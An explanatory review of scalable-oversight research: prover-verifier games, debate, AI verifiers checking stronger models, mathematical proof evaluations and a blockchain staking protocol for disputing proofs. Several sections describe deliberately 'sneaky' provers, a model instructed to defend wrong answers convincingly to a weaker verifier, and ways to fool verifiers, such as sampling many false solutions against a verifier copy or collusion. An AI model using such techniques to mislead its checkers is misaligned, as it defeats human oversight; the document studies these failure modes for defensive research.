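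The definition of "approximate" is loose here. A verifier that rejects true claims up to 45% of the time and accepts false ones up to 45% of the time still meets it, because the two error rates add up to 0.9. A single run of such a verifier gives only weak evidence, but many runs with fresh random choices could separate true claims from false ones.

### The difficulty of training for the worst case

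Suppose a verifier always rejects 999 of 1,000 false claims and always accepts the other one. Its average error on false claims is 0.1%, but its worst-case error is 100%. Ordinary training lowers the average error. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that it also brings the worst-case error close to its best possible value if the problem is regular enough, for example if similar inputs always have similar losses and bad cases aren't too rare. Programs are unlikely to be regular enough, because changing one character can turn a correct program into a wrong one. The alternative is to add an adversary that searches for the inputs on which the verifier does worst. This works only if the adversary can produce any input and finds the worst ones.

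The equilibrium is also hard to reach. Training the verifier has to account for how the prover will respond to each change in the verifier's rule, so the prover should learn faster than the verifier. Known methods for this converge only to a local equilibrium, one that is stable against small changes, and their exact form takes too much computation for large models. An approximation that takes less computation may not converge at all. Hammond and Adam-Day used neither these methods nor a worst-case adversary in their experiments.

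### Results on graphs and code

In the first task, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were the same except for the labels on the points. The prover and verifier both trained on 10,000 pairs. The prover had five graph-processing layers and the verifier only two, which limited what the verifier could determine alone. In the one-prover interactive protocol, the verifier could pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. With this protocol, it learned to classify pairs almost perfectly.

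Debate, the two-prover protocol, and Anil and colleagues' game brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task. The verifier can't use the strategy of asking for a matching point in a game where only the prover sends messages, and that strategy is harder to learn with two provers. The prover helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone but large enough to learn the strategy.

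The second task was to judge whether a Python program met its written specification. The dataset had 4,877 programming problems, each with one correct program and one in which a model had inserted a subtle bug. The median bug changed seven characters. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day trained each model over eight rounds on the conversations in which it had earned a reward.

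All the protocols made the verifier more accurate than one trained without a prover. The largest improvements, around 11%, came from the interactive protocols with one and two provers. The researchers also ran the verifier ten times on each test program and counted the programs it misjudged every time. The two-prover protocol did best on this rough measure of worst-case performance.

Some of the 11% probably reflects a weak baseline. The verifier without a prover initially rejected too many programs, and training only on its correct verdicts made this worse. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels during training, its accuracy rose considerably, while that of the interactive protocols changed little.

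The debate verifier had the same bias. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest this is also because the prover arguing for rejection has to point to only one bug, while its opponent has to show that there are none. When the true labels were mixed in, debate did particularly well on the worst-case measure, so the ranking of the protocols in this experiment depended partly on how the verifier was trained.

### Solutions that a small model can check

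Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used the game to make a model's written solutions easier for people to check. The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the task was school mathematics with known answers. The verifier's initial training took about a thousandth of the computing power that the prover's did.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers first trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on earlier ones.

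Their alternative worked in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains in two roles. As the helpful prover, it aims for correct solutions with high scores. As the "sneaky" prover, it aims for incorrect solutions with high scores.
3. The new solutions go into the next verifier's training data, and the models start again from their original weights.

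The mistakes in the sneaky solutions became harder to spot. In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50, so they need three gallons and pay $75 each. The sneaky solution's only error is to give 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which rounds up to four gallons, or $100 each.

Over the training rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Both changes suggest that solutions that are easy for a small model to check tend to be easy for people to check too, at least in school mathematics.

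OpenAI reports that the method improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that models trained in these two ways solved about 60% and 80% of problems, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

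Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by giving the two jobs to different models. They train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze its weights. A translator rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check, keeping the same answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers. It is given the right answer, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem.

Kim and Lee's theorem again concerns equilibria in which the verifier leads. A set of strategies is such an equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts every correct translation and rejects every argument for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues required a complete system to solve every problem correctly, but Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation when the solver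 is right. A solver that sometimes fails can therefore still be part of a complete and sound system.

The experiment used two open models, Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. Kim and Lee tested the models on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
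| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained much as Kirchner and colleagues did | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. However, since the setup rewards the translator for copying the answer, this doesn't show that the translations are easier to check, which is also needed. Kim and Lee had no people judge this, and report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

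The size of the tax in their comparison is also uncertain because the single prover had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. A single model that reasons privately before writing its proof might lose less accuracy, even without a separate translator.

Neither this theorem nor the similar one by Kirchner and colleagues requires the verifier to read the argument. A verifier that solved each problem itself and compared the answers would satisfy both. In practice, only the verifier's limited ability makes it rely on the prover's reasoning. This fits another of Kirchner and colleagues' results, in which a prover trained with a verifier as large as itself became accurate but wrote solutions that were hard to read. They suggest a different explanation, that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of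 a verifier similar to itself. They also couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

### What the equilibrium theorems leave open

The theorems describe what holds if training reaches an equilibrium, but nothing guarantees that it will for large neural networks. Anil and colleagues warn that a system deployed before reaching equilibrium could behave unexpectedly. Kirchner and colleagues aim only for an approximate, local equilibrium. Their theorem also assumes that the prover can learn any mapping from problems to solutions, which no real model can do.

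The theory of Kirchner and colleagues was not a reliable guide to training. Their theorem requires that a prover always earn more for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't. A helpful prover, for example, must earn more for any correct solution than for any incorrect one. The reward that worked best broke this rule by giving the same penalty to every solution with a below-average score, correct or not. A reward that followed the rule more closely worked less well, and the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool from one round to the next.

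Even a successful trained verifier has faced only some of the provers that the definition of soundness covers. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness against provers of the same model family, and in their experiments they relax this further by considering only a limited set of attacks. In *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026), a helpful prover and a misleading prover each select features of an image, and a verifier classifies the image from those features. Soundness is the share of images on which the verifier gives the right label or abstains when it sees the misleading prover's selection. The paper also derives a bound on how informative the helpful prover's selection is, but the bound depends on two quantities that can't in general be estimated from data, one of which compares the strength of the two provers. Turan and colleagues use the theory as motivation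 and don't measure the bound in their experiments.

Such a measurement can fall far short of a guarantee. Suppose a verifier looks nearly perfect on a test set because it accepts only one in 10,000 of the false solutions that a prover ordinarily writes. A prover with a copy of the verifier could write 10,000 versions of a false solution and submit the one with the highest score. If the verifier's errors on these versions are independent, it will accept at least one version 63% of the time, or 99% of the time if the prover writes 50,000.

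*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same distinction between limiting false acceptance for every prover and limiting the average error over a set of tasks. The fixed verifiers of self-proving models offer the first, stronger guarantee, but only where people can write the checking program. A model used as a verifier without training for it has neither guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) observes that such a model may reject sound arguments as well as accept flawed ones near the limit of its knowledge.

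### How much stronger adversaries help

One reply is that the gap narrows as the verifier trains against more varied and more capable provers, and the early experiments support this. In Anil and colleagues' image task, the verifier trained against an adversarial prover rejected nearly every false claim under attack, while the one trained only with a cooperative prover rejected none.

Kirchner and colleagues tested the reply at a larger scale. They used three different rewards to train new sneaky provers, which shared no weights with the helpful one, and counted the training steps each needed to fool the verifier. The number generally rose over five rounds. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding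 until round four.

These results measure how much effort an attack takes. They don't rule out exploitable flaws in a verifier, since an attack that fails in 8,000 steps might succeed in 80,000. Kirchner and colleagues call their tests "far from complete" and name established attack methods that they didn't try. More varied training data can only cover strategies that people have already found or that have appeared in training runs.

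The verifier's size also matters. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. If that reflects a real limit, verifiers will have to grow along with provers, but a person's ability to check solutions doesn't grow in this way.

Training stronger adversaries is risky because each round produces a model that is better at making false claims convincing. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to create flawed solutions for training AI critics. Hammond and Adam-Day caution that models trained to persuade a weaker verifier could also be used to manipulate people.

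## How often AI challengers find real errors

Any model that challenges claims, whether or not it was trained to, will miss some wrong claims and dispute some correct ones. The harm from these mistakes depends partly on what share of the claims are wrong.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a challenger disputes 80 of the wrong claims and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Only 80 of its 170 challenges, or 47%, are justified. Of the 830 claims it leaves alone, 20 are wrong, so a reader who accepts only unchallenged claims faces an error rate of 2.4% instead of 10%. However, the arbiter has to settle 170 disputes, 90 of them over correct claims.

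Challenges become less reliable as provers improve. If the prover makes a tenth as many errors, so that only 10 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, the same challenger disputes 8 of those and 99 of the 990 correct claims. The arbiter still hears 107 disputes, and 7.5% of them are justified.

How much a second challenger helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose each finds 80 of 100 wrong claims. If their misses are independent, the second finds, on average, 16 of the 20 errors the first missed, leaving 4. If they miss the same errors, all 20 remain. Either way, the second challenger can also dispute correct claims that the first did not. If ten challengers each dispute 10% of correct claims independently, a correct claim goes undisputed with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about 65% of correct claims are disputed by at least one challenger.

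The arbiter could instead hear only claims that two independent challengers both dispute. In the example, these would be 64 wrong claims and 9 correct ones, so 88% of the disputes would be justified. But 36 wrong claims would then be accepted instead of 20.

### Early experiments on debate

The first experiments on debate with language models measured how often a judge picked the right answer, which is not quite the same as how often a challenger finds an error. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people debated difficult questions about a text that the judge hadn't read, and they could show the judge short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in "consultancy", where a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' errors in these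 consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. After a debate, model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 48% without any help, and human judges answered 88% correctly, compared with 60%.

A debater who has the text can often refute a lie by quoting the right sentence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic tasks, where no such sentence exists. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant's side was assigned at random. But it clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and results on the other tasks were mixed. Those other tasks more closely resemble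 checking a long proof or a contract, where the challenger has to work out the flaw itself.

A looser form of debate, in which nobody has to take a side, detected errors poorly in a 2026 test. In *Trust but Verify*, three copies of a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, which are graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The copies read each other's answers and could revise their own over two rounds. The published percentages imply that they finally agreed on 189 questions and were wrong on 27 of these. They got 33 questions wrong in total, so using disagreement to flag errors would have missed 27 of them.

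### Giving one model the job of objecting

The main protocol in *Trust but Verify*, prover-verifier deliberation, makes one model responsible for finding fault:

1. The prover chooses an answer and backs it with three to five subclaims and a short argument.
2. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the subclaim that looks weakest.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends the subclaim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again.
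4. If the verifier hasn't accepted after 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected.

The prover and verifier are not trained for their roles. The verifier sees what the prover submits but not its private reasoning. A user relies only on answers that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed. All other answers count as disputed here, and a stronger model or a person could recheck them.

With Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, the paper's percentages imply that Haiku missed 24 of 46 wrong answers (52%) on GPQA Diamond and disputed 24 of 152 right ones (16%). When the researchers told Haiku to raise at least one challenge before accepting an answer, it missed 13 of 40 wrong answers (33%) and disputed 42 of 158 right ones (27%).

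*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), by the same three researchers, sorts such runs by whether the prover's first answer was right. It also includes 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test at the limits of expert knowledge. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Wrong answers missed | Right answers disputed | Disputes that were justified | Accepted answers that were wrong |
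|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 7 of 47 (15%) | 50 of 151 (33%) | 44% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 2 of 45 (4%) | 70 of 153 (46%) | 38% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA | 3 of 8 (38%) | 81 of 190 (43%) | 6% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 134 of 417 (32%) | 72 of 96 (75%) | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 110 of 298 (37%) | 57 of 215 (27%) | 77% | 41% |

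The share of disputes that are justified depends partly on how often the prover is wrong. The Gemini prover was wrong on only 8 questions, so only 5 of the Gemini verifier's 86 disputes were justified, even though this verifier disputed right answers about as often as GPT-5.4-mini did.

Haiku's miss rate of 15% on GPQA is far lower than the 33% and 52% in the May paper. It accepted 7 wrong answers here, compared with 13 and 24 in that paper, so the figures must come from different runs. Each run also covers each question only once, so none of these rates is a fixed property of the two models.

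On HLE, Haiku's verdicts didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. It accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval made an answer slightly less likely to be right, though the difference is small enough to be chance. To explain the result, *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenges answers it vaguely recognises and accepts those it can't evaluate at all. The stronger pair did better on the same questions, but 41% of the answers its verifier accepted were still wrong.

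The two papers differ on whether a user would notice this kind of failure. The May paper describes the collapse on HLE as a warning that requires no knowledge of the right answers. But the warning is the difference in accuracy between accepted and disputed answers, which, as the September paper points out, can't be computed without an answer key. A user with new, difficult questions sees only that the verifier has accepted some of the answers.

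The May paper also argues that a verifier can catch faulty reasoning without knowing the subject. Its main evidence is chemistry, where every answer that GPT-5.4-mini accepted was right. However, the percentages imply that it accepted only 15 of 93 answers and disputed 42 of the 57 right ones. A verifier that rejects most answers will accept few wrong ones, whether or not it can recognize faulty reasoning.

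The challenges did little to improve the answers. On GPQA, Sonnet answered 151 questions correctly before the exchange and 147 after it, GPT-5.4 went from 153 to 154, and Gemini went from 190 to 187. On HLE, GPT-5.5 improved somewhat, from 215 to 234.

### Errors that models share

A model that checks itself is the clearest case of shared blind spots. *Trust but Verify* tests Sonnet as both prover and verifier within a single response. When the instructions didn't require a challenge, Sonnet accepted its own answer every time. When they required at least one, it missed 20 of 42 wrong answers and disputed 52 of 156 right ones. Haiku, a smaller model acting as a separate verifier under the same requirement, missed 13 of 40 and disputed 42 of 158. Haiku did better on both measures, but with only about 40 wrong answers in each run, the difference could be partly due to chance. The experiment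 also can't show whether the benefit came from using a different model or only from separating the two roles.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly finds some of its errors. In one test, Sonnet solved each question eight times, and its answer was treated as reliable only if all eight attempts agreed. They agreed on 142 questions, but the answer was wrong on 12 of those. If the attempts erred independently, eight identical wrong answers would be very rare.

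Haiku disputed Sonnet's answers on 8 of those 12 questions and missed the other 4. That is a third, about the same as its miss rate for wrong answers in general. Haiku's misses therefore appear to be independent of how consistently Sonnet repeated a mistake, though the sample is small. On 107 questions, Sonnet was unanimous and Haiku accepted its answer. Four of those answers were wrong, which is a lower error rate than either test achieved alone, but only 54% of the questions passed both tests.

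In one comparison, a verifier from a different company than the prover was no better at finding errors. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-pro missed 4 of 14 wrong answers and Google's own Flash-Lite missed 3 of 11. GPT-5.5-pro disputed fewer right answers (22%, compared with 42% for Flash-Lite), but the prover had up to six attempts per question with GPT-5.5-pro and only one with Flash-Lite, which gave right answers more chances to be accepted. The six-attempt procedure took about 29 model calls per question, compared with 4 for the single attempt.

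### A prover that lies on purpose

In all of these runs, the prover defended the answer it judged best. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also reports a run in which Sonnet was given the right answers to the GPQA questions and told to defend a wrong answer to each. Haiku, the verifier, wasn't told this and accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). In a second run, Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18 (9.1%), an increase that could easily be due to chance.

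These rates are lower than the 15% of honest mistakes that Haiku missed. One likely reason is that Sonnet had to lie about every question, including easy ones where a wrong answer is hard to defend. Its honest mistakes were concentrated on questions that were hard for it, and these may well have been hard for Haiku too. If so, tests with invented errors overstate how well a challenger will catch a prover's honest mistakes.

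The two sets of instructions also cover only two of the strategies a dishonest prover might use. Neither run used a prover that had trained against Haiku or could try many arguments and keep the most convincing, so the researchers don't treat either rate as a bound on what a determined dishonest prover could achieve.

### When a passed check counts as evidence

Under the September paper's theory, a real guarantee requires every check that counts to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the prover answers. In the paper's example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser can't check everything. The organiser lists all the requirements, for example that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap, and checks one at random in each round. With 100 requirements, a schedule that contains a conflict has at least a 1% chance of failing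 each check.

People also make mistakes while checking. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). If a correct check catches a false claim half the time and the person does it correctly 90% of the time, the bound is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

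The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by 0.55, the maximum probability that a false claim passes a check. A failed check sets the score to zero and ends the review with a rejection. To limit false acceptances to 5%, the organiser accepts only when the score reaches 20. A false claim's score doesn't grow on average, because it is divided by 0.55 with probability at most 0.55 and otherwise becomes zero. A quantity that starts at 1, can't be negative and doesn't grow on average reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. This holds even if the prover adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

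In this example, reaching 20 takes six passed checks. A correct claim has to survive all six, and if the prover always supplies what the person needs, it has at least a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of doing so. If the person does each check correctly 99% of the time, five checks are enough and this minimum rises to 95%. More checks reduce false acceptances but reject more correct claims, just as more challengers do.

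For the schedule with 100 requirements, each check provides very little evidence. With 90% reliability, the organiser needs 332 passed checks, far more than the 20 rounds the paper allows. The guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes that many checks is practically zero, although the real chance may be higher because a person who misreads an entry may still pass it.

Several small checks can be better than one large one. The paper compares a person who multiplies two matrices directly with one who runs five rounds of Freivalds' check. Direct multiplication is exact, but the paper assumes the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so the bound on false acceptances is 6.2%, above the 5% target. Each round of Freivalds' check is easier and about 99% reliable. After five rounds, the bound is 3.3%, and the person accepts a correct product at least 91% of the time. Nobody measured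 these reliabilities, and direct multiplication would also meet the target if it were somewhat easier for the person.

Prover-verifier deliberation meets none of the conditions for this guarantee. Haiku chose its challenges freely, with no known chance of exposing an error, and kept no score. It could also accept an answer without asking anything. The researchers therefore say that the theorems don't apply to its verdicts, and that runs without people can't show how reliably people carry out checks. They had already said in the May paper that soundness and completeness don't carry over to ordinary language models. In that paper they also assume an honest prover, and warn that a strategic prover or two colluding models could defeat the protocol.

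Earlier experiments with people give some reason for caution. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites one in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. In another, explanations from a language model made fact-checkers faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

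### Research mathematics

Unlike a multiple-choice question, a new proof has no answer key, so it can take an expert days to find out whether a challenger missed an error.

Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, used OpenAI's gpt-5 as both prover and verifier, changing only the instructions. The prover writes a proof, and the verifier either accepts it or identifies where it goes wrong and gives evidence. The prover can then try again, up to a fixed number of times. Once a proof is accepted, the prover translates it into Lean. A person confirms that the assumptions and conclusion match the original theorem, and Lean checks the rest.

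According to the abstract, this procedure solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and settled almost a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory. But the third version of the paper, dated 7 November 2025, opens with a notice that readers should not yet take any of the proofs as correct. The partly manual translation into Lean was taking much longer than expected, and Le Duc and Liberti were still separating correct proofs from wrong ones with the help of outside experts. The gpt-5 verifier had already accepted these proofs, so Le Duc and Liberti evidently didn't regard its approval as enough. The notice doesn't include the number of accepted proofs that had turned out to be wrong, which would show how often the verifier missed an error.

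First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has collected better evidence. It tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. For the first batch, in February 2026, anyone could submit solutions, and participants discussed the solutions' correctness in an online forum. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

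According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers' own trials with public models produced confident proofs for all ten problems in that batch, but only two survived expert review. OpenAI submitted its own attempts and, after consulting experts, thought six were probably correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six.

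For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and an editorial board used their reports to give one of four verdicts. Revisions counted as minor if referees would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without needing to check the result themselves. Seventeen solutions passed as essentially flawless or with minor revisions, three needed major revisions, and the board rejected 19.

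The failed solutions show that a challenger in mathematics has to be able to spot missing detail and check citations. Many solutions gave routine steps in great detail but said little about the difficult one, often citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. For the problem in metric geometry, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the problem itself and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. That paper contains no such theorem, so a challenger could expose the error by checking the paper.

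Other errors take expert knowledge to find. In a problem on random processes, the same model cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere. The result holds only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions with total probability zero, and the whole proof depended on the difference. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. In another field, the referees agreed that one solution had a major gap and spent a long time trying to fill it themselves, but they disagreed on whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

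At least five of the 22 failed solutions came with an admission that the proof was incomplete. A challenger adds little in those cases, but is needed when an incomplete proof is presented as complete.

Three of the four systems in the second batch included AI challengers. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes these systems, called harnesses, as programs that put a question to one chatbot and have another check the answer, often repeatedly. The harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, was built on GPT-5.5 Pro, which was also tested alone. Both passed on the same five problems, so the harness's extra computation, including the checking, produced no additional passing solutions. The harness cost $4,799 to run, compared with $117 for the model alone.

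ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly by researchers at ETH Zurich, did better. Models from three companies vetted or improved GPT-5.5 Pro's answers. Its answers to six problems passed, including two that GPT-5.5 Pro alone had failed. For one of those two, it found a new proof that impressed the referees. A technical fault left it without an answer to a seventh problem. The improvement may come from using challengers with different blind spots, but it may also come from making more attempts. The harnesses tried to check their references, but the referees still found many missing or false citations.

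Abouzaid and colleagues don't report how often an AI referee would have agreed with the human referees. But they published the 39 solutions with the referees' reports, so someone could give the solutions to a model and count its misses and false alarms.

The third batch followed in October 2026 with newer models. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Systems now lose points for wrong answers, to encourage them to give no answer instead. If this works, fewer submitted proofs will be wrong, and a larger share of a challenger's objections will be false alarms.

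First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of the ten problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, now built on Astra and several other models, solved nine for $1,888. A system based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. ProofCouncil also improved on Astra alone in its citations, which a challenger can check without understanding the whole proof. Seven of its ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with four of Astra's.

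## Stakes and bounties for disputing a mathematical proof

The AI verifiers in those experiments lost nothing when they disputed a correct answer or accepted a wrong one. Journal referees are in a similar position. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* points out that a referee may suffer for overlooking an error but hardly ever for rejecting a valid proof, and that experts gain little by refuting the many flawed proofs of famous conjectures. A referee can also call almost any proof incomplete, because proofs leave out details unless they are written out for a machine to check.

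In that 2021 paper, Sylvain Carré, Franck Gabriel, Clément Hongler, Gustavo Lacerda and Gloria Capano propose SPRIG (Smart Proofs via Recursive Information Gathering), a protocol in which both sides pay for being wrong. It would run as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the deposits and pays them out by fixed rules.

### A proof as a tree of statements

To prove a theorem in SPRIG, a prover lists intermediate statements in a formal language such as Lean's. Each may rely on the ones before it, and the last one gives the theorem. The prover doesn't have to justify the statements at first, but anyone who doubts one can ask for its proof, which is another list of statements one level down. The number of levels is limited, and at level 0 the prover must give a machine-level proof.

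To prove that there are infinitely many primes, for example, the prover might post three statements, where N! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N:

1. For every N from 2 upwards, no whole number from 2 to N divides N! + 1.
2. For every N from 2 upwards, there is a prime larger than N.
3. There are infinitely many primes.

A reader who doubts the second statement can dispute it. The prover might reply that, by the first statement, every prime factor of N! + 1 is larger than N, so a prime larger than N exists. The reader can then dispute either part of this reply.

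The full tree is as long as a machine-level proof, but the parties expand only the branches that somebody doubts. Two earlier blockchain proposals, Qeditas and Mathcoin, required a machine-level proof of everything. SPRIG requires one only when a dispute reaches the bottom of the tree, which should happen rarely, if ever, according to the paper.

Because the statements are formal, a prover can't switch between two meanings of a word the way the dishonest debaters did in the physics debates. But someone has to formalize the theorem and every intermediate statement before the game starts, and readers still have to check that the formal theorem is the intended one.

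### Deadlines and payments

Whoever opens a SPRIG instance sets the deadlines, the deposits and the maximum length of a proof for every level. The game then runs as follows:

1. The prover posts the theorem with its list of statements and deposits a stake.
2. Until a first deadline, anyone can dispute a statement by depositing a bounty. If nobody does, the claim stands and the prover gets the stake back.
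3. Until a second deadline, anyone can answer the dispute. They deposit a stake and post either a list of statements one level down or a machine-level proof.
4. Others can dispute the new list in the same way. A program checks any machine-level proof, and whoever submitted it pays for the computation.

A dispute succeeds if no answer to it stands, and a claim is rejected if any dispute about it succeeds. The prover therefore wins by default if nobody disputes the claim, but the challenger wins if a dispute goes unanswered.

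If the prover has staked $20 and a challenger deposits $5 to dispute a statement, the first person whose answer stands receives the $5. If no answer stands, the challenger gets the $5 back, and the first challenger to defeat the claim also wins the $20. The author of a failed answer loses two stakes, one to the challenger whose dispute they tried to answer and the other to the first challenger who defeated the answer.

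Someone other than the original prover can answer challenges. A person with a good idea could post an outline and leave the details to others, provided the outline is clear enough for them to defend.

SPRIG rejects a correct proof if nobody supplies the details in time. It therefore tests whether people can expand a proof within the limits, which is a stricter condition than the theorem being true. Below, a "valid" proof is one that passes this test.

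The paper also suggests variants, including a stake that rises over time. An author who fears an obvious slip could start with a small stake, so that an early discovery costs little, and raise it later to attract a thorough search. Challengers who see an error early have a reason not to wait for the higher stake, because somebody else might dispute the claim first.

### A game with two levels

The full protocol is too complex to solve, so the paper analyses a game with one prover, one challenger and two levels. Both players are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average winnings.

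The prover knows the probability P that its proof is valid. The challenger knows only that every value of P between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so half of all proofs are valid. If the challenger disputes the claim, the prover finds out whether the proof is valid and, if it is, can produce the machine-level proof.

The prover stakes σ₂ on the claim and σ₁ on its reply to a dispute. The challenger deposits β₁ for the first dispute and β₀ for the second. The prover also values acceptance for its own sake, with a benefit of B₂ if nobody disputes the claim, B₁ if the claim stands after one reply, and B₀ if acceptance requires a machine-level proof. In the paper's baseline, B₂ is 10, B₁ and B₀ are 40, and σ₁, β₁ and β₀ are 5. The last two columns of the table use a stake σ₂ of 20.

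| How the game ends | Prover's payoff | Challenger's payoff | Prover, σ₂ = 20 | Challenger, σ₂ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prover doesn't post | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The challenger doesn't dispute | B₂ | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The prover concedes after the first dispute | −σ₂ | σ₂ | −20 | 20 |
| The prover replies and the challenger stops | B₁ + β₁ | −β₁ | 45 | −5 |
| The challenger disputes again and the prover has a machine-level proof | B₀ + β₀ + β₁ | −β₀ − β₁ | 50 | −10 |
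| The challenger disputes again and the prover has no such proof | −σ₂ − σ₁ | σ₂ + σ₁ | −25 | 25 |

The game has exactly one perfect Bayesian equilibrium for any set of parameters. Depending on the parameters, the challenger disputes every claim, some claims or none.

### The baseline with a stake of 20

With a stake of 20, the challenger disputes every claim. Working backwards from the last move shows why.

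After a reply, the challenger can stop and lose 5. If it disputes again, it loses 10 when the proof is valid and wins 25 when the prover is bluffing. The two options have the same expected value if 6/7 of the replies (about 86%) come from valid proofs.

A prover with an invalid proof can concede and lose 20. If it bluffs, it gains 45 when the challenger stops and loses 25 when the challenger disputes again. Conceding and bluffing have the same expected payoff if the challenger disputes 13/14 (92.9%) of the replies. The players have to mix their moves in these proportions, because everybody would bluff if the challenger never disputed, and nobody would bluff if it always did, so disputing would only lose it bounties.

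The prover gains 49.6 on average from a valid proof and loses 20 on an invalid one, whether it concedes or bluffs. Posting a proof is profitable on average if 49.6 × P is more than 20 × (1 − P), where P is the probability that the proof is valid. This means that P must be above about 0.287.

The posted proofs have values of P between 0.287 and 1, so 64.4% of them are valid. The prover replies for every valid proof, and valid proofs make up 6/7 of its replies, so it replies for about 75% of all posted proofs and concedes the rest. The challenger wins 20 on each concession and loses an average of 5 on each reply. Its average gain is about 1.2 per claim, so it disputes every claim.

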